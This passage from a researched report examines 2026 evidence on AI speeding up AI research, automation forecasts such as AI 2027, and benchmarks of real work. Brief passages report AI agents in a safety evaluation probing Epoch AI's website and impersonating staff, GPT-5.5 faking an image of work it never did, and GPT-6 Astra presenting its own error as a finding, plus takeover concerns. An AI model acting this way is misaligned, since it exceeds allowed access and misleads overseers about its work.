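METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold uplift would make research 3.9 times as fast, well above the range METR thought plausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed testing a claimed four-fold uplift by asking whether Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if every technical employee could do four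 hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. It considered even a four-fold uplift very unlikely for that spring's models.

In May, METR had already criticised the use of staff surveys in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also pointed to its own earlier research, which had found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

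People may be honestly reporting gains on the parts of the job where AI helps most. Anthropic tests internally how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who had just seen that speedup might well report a 12-fold gain, even though most of their work had hardly changed.

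### An estimate from the volume of code

Kwa avoided opinions by starting from the eight-fold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* for the second quarter of 2026. Kwa worked out how large a gain in productivity this implied, using a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

The exponents reflect an assumption that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8.

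In the 100-day example, the total amount of code could at most double, because each project needed a fixed amount. The eight-fold rise shows that researchers don't keep the amount of code per project fixed. When code is easier to produce, they choose approaches that use more of it, for example by running an extra experiment instead of debating whether to run it.

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would want little extra of it, so an eight-fold rise in code would imply that AI had made coding about 23 times faster, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If it is a good substitute, a five-fold increase in coding speed would explain the same rise, because researchers would move most of their time into coding. The labour uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases, but it falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds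 up routine code much more than critical code.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range cuts the eight-fold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and nobody else has checked the mathematics.

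By Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 2.5 would make research about 1.7 times as fast. The 1.8-fold acceleration that METR attributes to AI would require an uplift of about 2.9. The two estimates are close, given that Kwa's data end in June and Anthropic has trained stronger models since. Both come from Anthropic's records, so they aren't fully independent, but Kwa's calculation makes a doubling by October look reasonable without relying on benchmarks or people's impressions of their own speed.

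### The 2025 developer trial

The best-known reason to distrust such impressions is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced developers worked on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

The trial is now a poor guide to what AI can do because it used the models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa also blames part of the misjudgement on the developers' inexperience with AI. METR tried to repeat the experiment and explained in February 2026 why the new data were unreliable. More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR thought their absence probably made the measured benefit too small. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some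 participants ran several agents at once, so METR could not tell how long each task had taken. METR believed that developers now gained more from AI than a year earlier, but it had only very weak evidence of how much.

Companies may never run a better trial, because they would have to take AI away from some of their researchers for weeks. The old result is still relevant to the 12-fold polls because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

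### What could hold automated research back

METR considered four possible bottlenecks: the supply of better methods, compute for training, compute for experiments, and data. It found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them is.

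Compute for experiments would limit AI labour most directly. An agent that prepares ten experiments in an hour is of little use to a team whose chips can run only two. But Kwa estimates that compute is tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies the resources going into research by 1.6 a year, even if AI becomes no more helpful. If compute grew eight-fold in two years and labour uplift reached 3.5, those resources would be about five times as large as before AI. Progress would speed up by less than that if improvements kept getting harder to find.

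Revenue creates a second, slower feedback loop, since better models bring in money that pays for more chips. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eight-fold annual rate in early 2026.

Research judgement may be the tighter limit. In April Anthropic found that AI was speeding up engineering much more than the choice of what to research, and in September it still rated Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers. In the 100-day project, making the coding 24 times faster instead of 12 would raise the overall speedup only from 1.85 times to 1.92. Making the other half of the work twice as fast, with coding still 12 times faster, would raise it to 3.4. Early signs of AI doing research by itself therefore matter more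 for the pace after 2026 than further gains in programming.

Companies could also slow down on purpose. On 12 September, during METR's visit, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. In the weeks that followed, Anthropic finished training another model, which is still unreleased.

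## Models that predict when AI research will be automated

If AI keeps taking over more of the work of improving AI, companies will eventually no longer need human researchers. The best-known attempt to calculate when this will happen comes from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its scenario *AI 2027* drew wide attention in April 2025. The group's forecasters then changed their predicted dates to years later, before moving them earlier again. By November 2026, all of them expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

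### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading AI company. As the company's effective compute grows, its AI gets better at coding, which determines how quickly the company can set up experiments, and at "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. The project reported in August 2026 that Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, thought the best researcher at such a company got about four times as much value from each experiment as a typical researcher there.

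The model calculates how much research gets done from the total coding done by people and AI agents, the chips available for experiments, and research taste. Research makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and further improves the AI's coding and research taste. However, ideas become harder to find, so each further gain in efficiency takes more research. Better coding also helps less and less once experiments are ready to run but have to wait for chips.

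The forecasts concern a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has the research taste of the best human researcher, so the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers without AI. The next milestones are TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is far better than the best people.

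The group originally dated the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons and guessing how long a task such an AI would have to complete. The result depended heavily on the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo preferred a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last, which put the Automated Coder in about 2029. Steady doubling, with everything else unchanged, put it in 2034. Steady doubling every four months, the faster pace of recent years, put it in 2030. The group acknowledged that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The group runs the model many times with different values, and each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgement.

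### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes the feedback loop between AI and AI research in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that this loop makes progress accelerate only if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

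Suppose that AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on how much harder it is. Economists measure this with a number called r, which is how many times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers do the work. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

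| r | Extra work for each doubling | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 7.1 months | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | 6.0 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 5.3 months | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times | 4.3 months | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The co-authors include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. In the example above, progress becomes ten times as fast after 19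 months if r is 1.9, but only after four years if r is 1.2.

The example also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research with the same chips. Greenblatt's rough formula for combining labour and chips implies that they would do only 1.46 times as much. Progress would then hardly accelerate even if r were 1.9, and would slow down if r were 1.2. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of efficiency would have to multiply research labour by between 1.9 and 2.9, depending on r. That could happen if the AI researchers become better as well as more numerous. The AI Futures Project therefore concentrates on research taste, since a company with a fixed number of chips can still choose better experiments.

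In December 2025 the group doubted that better research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed faster than the last. With Lifland's median parameters, and no gains from coding or new chips, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. But a simulated company could still reach superintelligence without the doublings getting faster, because it kept buying chips.

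Even if r is well above 1, the later doublings may be slower than the table suggests. A company has to train a new model before it can use most improvements, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that forecasters have neglected how long each trip round the loop takes, and that runaway growth is harder to achieve than models borrowed from economics imply. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

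### What the date in *AI 2027* meant

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, AI that does not share human goals eventually turns against people. In the other, a small group of officials and technology executives ends up with most of the power.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's mode, or most likely year. Many readers took it as the median, the date by which the authors thought the events described were more likely than not to have happened. The median had already moved to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The authors kept the earlier date partly because rewriting the story would have been annoying.

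A scenario that always takes the most likely next step can be plausible at every step and still be much too fast overall. It tends to finish even earlier than the mode, which is the most likely total time. Suppose each of three steps has a 50% chance of taking 4 months, a 30% chance of taking 8 and a 20% chance of taking 20. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a scenario that finishes in 12 months. The most likely total is 16 months, because there are three ways for exactly one step to take 8 months and the others 4. The median is 24 months, twice as long as the scenario.

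### How closely events have followed the scenario

The group has graded the scenario's many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of small software repairs, by the middle of 2025, but the actual record was 74.5%.

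Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that by the group's own estimate, the productivity gain from AI was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A member of the group replied that revenue, a better sign of usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction.

By August the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. In the scenario, coding is automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, the same progress would take 28 months, until August 2027. The political predictions were less accurate. In the scenario, China has combined its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, and the forecasters saw no sign of that.

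### Later dates, then earlier ones

The forecasters' median dates have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
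| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is more capable than either, so the change in November is larger than it looks in the table.

The group moved its dates later in December 2025 mainly because it had corrected its model. With median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from predicting a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and contained a bug. Slower expected growth in chips and staff, the limited supply of chips for experiments, and new parameter estimates each added about a year. Lifland's own date moved by only about two years because Lifland had never fully trusted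 the old model.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI had improved faster than they expected. They had previously assumed that time horizons doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now assumed four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, so he lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate.

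No one knew whether that was the right bar, so in August the group added two methods that depend less on time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen tenfold with every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would be about 20 for an Automated Coder, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

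The calculation's weak point is its estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on METR's attempt to repeat its trial with developers. With that starting value, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggest that the gain doubles every three and a half months. That rate, with a starting uplift of 2, would bring the date forward to November 2027.

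All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat reassuring. The forecasters still disagreed widely about the chance of an Automated Coder by the start of 2030. Lifland gave it 50%, Brendan Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo nearly 90%. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of that size by November. In *AI 2027*, the same speed-up comes five months later than it apparently did at Anthropic.

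All the forecasters now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030. They compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from AI |
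| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 | Also leaves out further speed-up |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| Davidson's simple model | 2027 | Assumes that software progress alone keeps accelerating |
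| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 | Uses a small, unusual set of simulations |

For the last method, the group kept its old model, discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate, and examined the rest. With Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of simulations would remain. Those simulations are extreme in other ways too. In a typical one, AI already has the research taste of an average human researcher by September 2026, which partly explains why full automation follows so soon. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

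A model that gave only a 4% chance to something that then happened may have had the right structure but the wrong parameters, and discarding the simulations that didn't match what happened would fix that. If the model is instead missing something important, the remaining simulations would match November by accident and predict 2027 badly. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

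The methods are also less independent than they appear in the table. Nearly all of them start from Anthropic's data, so an error in that data would affect several dates. Three methods had also given similar dates in August, and the forecasters abandoned those dates in November.

### Disagreements about 2027

The new dates rely heavily on a METR report whose most important evidence is secret. Lifland and colleagues named it as the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it would have sped up progress by a factor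 of about 1.24 instead of 1.7, and the August forecasts would need far less revision.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far. *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said it would be surprising if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Mowshowitz also asked why the report had surprised anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. This criticism of the forecasters is reasonable, though a company's account of its own progress is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

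Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause. Mother Jones called the six-month prospect an outlier and noted that even most people who worry about such risks think they are a few years away.

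Ramez Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam calculated from the available data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so, but conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Naam later argued from OpenAI's internal data that the length of tasks its agents can reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implies. METR's report makes the argument about the loop harder to defend, because it is hard to see how such a weak loop could have nearly doubled the pace of progress. The argument about task length is a more serious problem for the 2027 dates, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do the whole job, including the untidy parts.

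Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether rapid progress would require more chips. Chan and colleagues say that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a frontier model, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments.

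Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of the objection, because progress has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of chips. The shortage could still come later, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Methods that work well only in large models would also do less for a company that could not increase the size of its training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that this effect is probably small, but the argument relies on a guess about how companies measure their progress. Davidson asked the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

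Davidson also considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A planner could therefore accept the 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher and still doubt that superintelligence would follow within months.

The evidence on research taste is mixed. In August Halstead mentioned early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing between research options, on tasks whose answers could be checked. But METR's staff found none of the tests that the models designed useful. The straight-line extrapolation to the summer of 2027 depends on taste improving in work like designing tests, as well as in tasks with checkable answers.

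### If developers slow down

All the group's recent dates assume that no one deliberately slows AI development. Until August, some of its forecasters had instead allowed for government intervention. The group then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, because it thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance that companies or governments slow development enough to delay it past the end of that year. The overall chance that it arrives in 2027 is then 75% of 60%, or 45%. Two people who report 60% and 45% might therefore agree about the technology and differ only in whether their figures account for a slowdown.

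In 2025 planners could mostly ignore this. That became harder after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes a second essay by Amodei, which sets out what a law on the subject should contain and lists steps Anthropic has taken alone. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its newly trained models predict text, so that outsiders could see how fast frontier models are improving. But because President Trump is opposed, companies would have to hold back voluntarily, and their rivals might not.

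The AI Futures Project also argues that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and that the whole industry should pause and then seek an international agreement. If governments took that advice, AI would not reach the milestone by the end of 2027, and nobody could tell from that alone whether the forecast had been wrong. The August version of the model can simulate policies that restrict the compute available for AI development, so the group could at least publish a separate forecast date for each policy before anyone adopts it.

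## From test scores to work in the economy

The companies that build AI adopt each new model as soon as they have it. Most other employers take much longer, so even with a correct forecast of AI's abilities in 2030, a planner would not know how much work AI will be doing by then. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long delay in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades.

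### The normal-technology argument

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the route from invention to economic effect into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters learn to use the products, for instance by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Making a product reliable takes longer than producing an impressive demonstration, and in a field like medicine someone also has to show that the product is safe. Firms then have to reorganise jobs around it, and legislators may have to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

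The last stage can hold up a technology long after it works. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. For a similar reason, they doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. An AI can improve its own design, but they argue that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are mostly outside the system.

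Their argument therefore doesn't require AI progress to slow down. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They also wrote that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. So the mathematical proofs of 2026 do not refute it, and hardly any other news about AI's abilities could. They have made a few predictions that are easier to test, including that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

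In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied the argument to particular occupations. In February, with Justin Curl, they argued that AI would not automatically make legal services cheaper. In June they argued that it had not replaced software engineers and would not. In August they concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The claim about engineers has been right so far even at Anthropic, where people still direct the work. But their prediction about engineers has no time limit, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace even the best AI researchers in 2027.

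Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that recursive self-improvement was the main point of disagreement and was surprised that the essay barely mentioned it. Self-improvement also matters for adoption, because if automated research produced an AI that could join a company as a remote employee, learn its procedures and attend its meetings, the company would have to reorganise much less than factories did when they switched to electric motors.

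*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply, by oliviahelens, disputes the evidence for slow adoption. The original essay cited a finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Those figures predate useful AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how quickly firms will adopt agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while companies are developing it. A later incident weakens that claim. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026, AI agents in a safety evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents did not reach any private data, but they did this during a test, when nobody had put them to work for a customer.

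### Tests on real work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is one of several attempts to measure how close AI is to doing people's jobs. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The best models' output was approaching the experts' in quality, and had been improving at a roughly steady rate.

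GDPval tasks are more clearly specified than most jobs. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted that models succeeded when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules, but did less well in occupations where people have to work out what a client really wants. The public scores may also be too high. Mercor, which sells test and training data to AI developers, tested five models on its own extended version of GDPval. The models scored 79% to 86% on the public tasks but only 58% to 65% on Mercor's. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score and the highest score on the extended version. If Mercor's tasks were just harder, the models should have ranked in about the same order on both, so some developers have probably tuned their models to the public tasks.

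*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used complete freelance projects instead. The Decoder reported that the test contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that a panel of 40 people judged the results. The best success rate on this test has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%.

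The odds of success grew about seven-fold in eight months. At that pace the success rate would pass 50% early in 2027, although some of the gain came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models stronger software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. It also allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If the model spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, which is more than the freelancer charged. The client would also have to check the results to find the one in six that was acceptable.

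The Center's results complicate projections of task length, because agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt, without human help, and was given a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or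 sent it back for revision.

The models may have met the easier criteria first, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that the newest models also fell short of the employee standard. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

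AI does worst when it has to find the relevant information itself. AA-Briefcase tests AI on office projects that would take people weeks, with the material scattered across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

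At the other extreme, Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT, asked workers to judge AI's performance on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their occupations, drawn from the US government's catalogue. From 17,000 evaluations they concluded that performance was already high and rising across a wide range of tasks at once. They found little sign of the abrupt surges on small sets of tasks that they associate with METR's work. These results are compatible with the failures at Epoch. An AI can get steadily better at most of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job, because someone has to decide which tasks need doing and fit the results together. For this reason Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to accompany real usefulness, but warned that even high scores would not imply the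 automation of whole professions.

### Learning, judgement and reliability

New employees get better at their job over the first few months. An AI model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once training ends, so an agent can carry experience forward only in notes or the text in front of it. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. That was in July, before GPT-6 Astra, which has shown on ARC-AGI-3 that it can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But learning a game in one sitting is easier than remembering for months how a particular client likes things done. Without that kind of memory, an agent starts every task like METR's outside contractors, who were much slower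 than the people who knew the software.

Models also showed poor judgement in Epoch's tests. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still designed a chart cluttered with far too much information. Lapses like these are harder for an employer to catch than simple errors. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. A reviewer could notice this only by opening the 3D model. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had built to save money passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%.

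Reliability means getting the same task right every time. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) described a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because it has lagged behind accuracy. OpenAI published one such figure in November. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If all the questions were equally hard, it would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). That would impress someone trying it out, but a firm that asked each question every day for a week would get at least one wrong answer to more than a third of them.

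Models have become much better at long tasks. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write a prototype operating system that runs on a laptop. Mantell and Stewart reported that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic level. At the hardest level, the best model wins 20%, compared with about 85% for top human players. Both tasks give clear feedback, since a program runs or crashes and a game is won or lost.

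Nobody yet knows how well these gains carry over to work without such feedback. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes attempts to find out, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, lists four main open questions about when AGI will arrive, and one of them is why AI does so much better at clean tasks than at messy ones. If messy work is simply harder, AI should be able to do it a year or two after clean work, well before 2030. If it requires continual learning and developers don't find a way to provide it, the gap could remain at the end of the decade.

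### Robots

Most projections for 2030 leave out physical work or treat it separately. The definition of AGI that Ethan Mollick used in One Useful Thing explicitly excludes it, along with most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

General-purpose models have nevertheless begun to control robots. On RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.2's predecessor. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, said that Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic showed the model controlling real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and said that its skills had improved even on tasks it was never trained to do. These tasks are short, take place in tidy surroundings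 and are much simpler than cleaning a hotel room.

People often explain the slow progress of robots with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup. In January 2026 Narayanan called it "neither true nor useful", and a score that more than doubles from one model to the next gives his view some support. There are more specific reasons to expect physical work to lag. The web contains trillions of words but very few recordings of how hard a hand has to grip. A robot has to react in real time, and it can't undo mistakes like breaking a glass, whereas a programmer can undo a bad edit. Forecasters also have much less data to extrapolate from, since two scores on a new test are too few to establish a trend.

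A new AI model can run on millions of existing chips within weeks, but even a robot that could do most manual jobs would take years to spread, because factories have to build each one. If they made 100,000 such robots in 2028 and doubled their output every year, there would be 700,000 by the end of 2030, compared with roughly 170 million American workers.

### Revenue, use and productivity

The revenue of AI companies is the clearest sign that customers find AI useful. It has been growing several-fold a year but is still small compared with the whole economy. OpenAI's $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 was less than 0.1% of American GDP, and even $500 billion in 2030 would be under 2%. Revenue can understate the benefit, because a customer may pay $20 for something that saves a day of work, or overstate it, because some firms pay for AI that their staff hardly use.

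AI's effect on productivity depends on how many work hours people use it in and how much time it saves. If AI saved a quarter of the time in the 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in which Americans used it in 2024, it would have saved between 0.1% and 0.9% of all working time. Most of that range is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity. Use has grown a lot since then, but the time people spend checking what agents produce now has to be subtracted from the time saved.

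National statistics can also miss part of AI's contribution. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that official figures understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out value created by companies that design chips but do not manufacture them, above all Nvidia. The missing growth is real, but it comes from producing AI hardware and does not depend on whether the chips are used, so it is not evidence of hidden productivity gains in offices.

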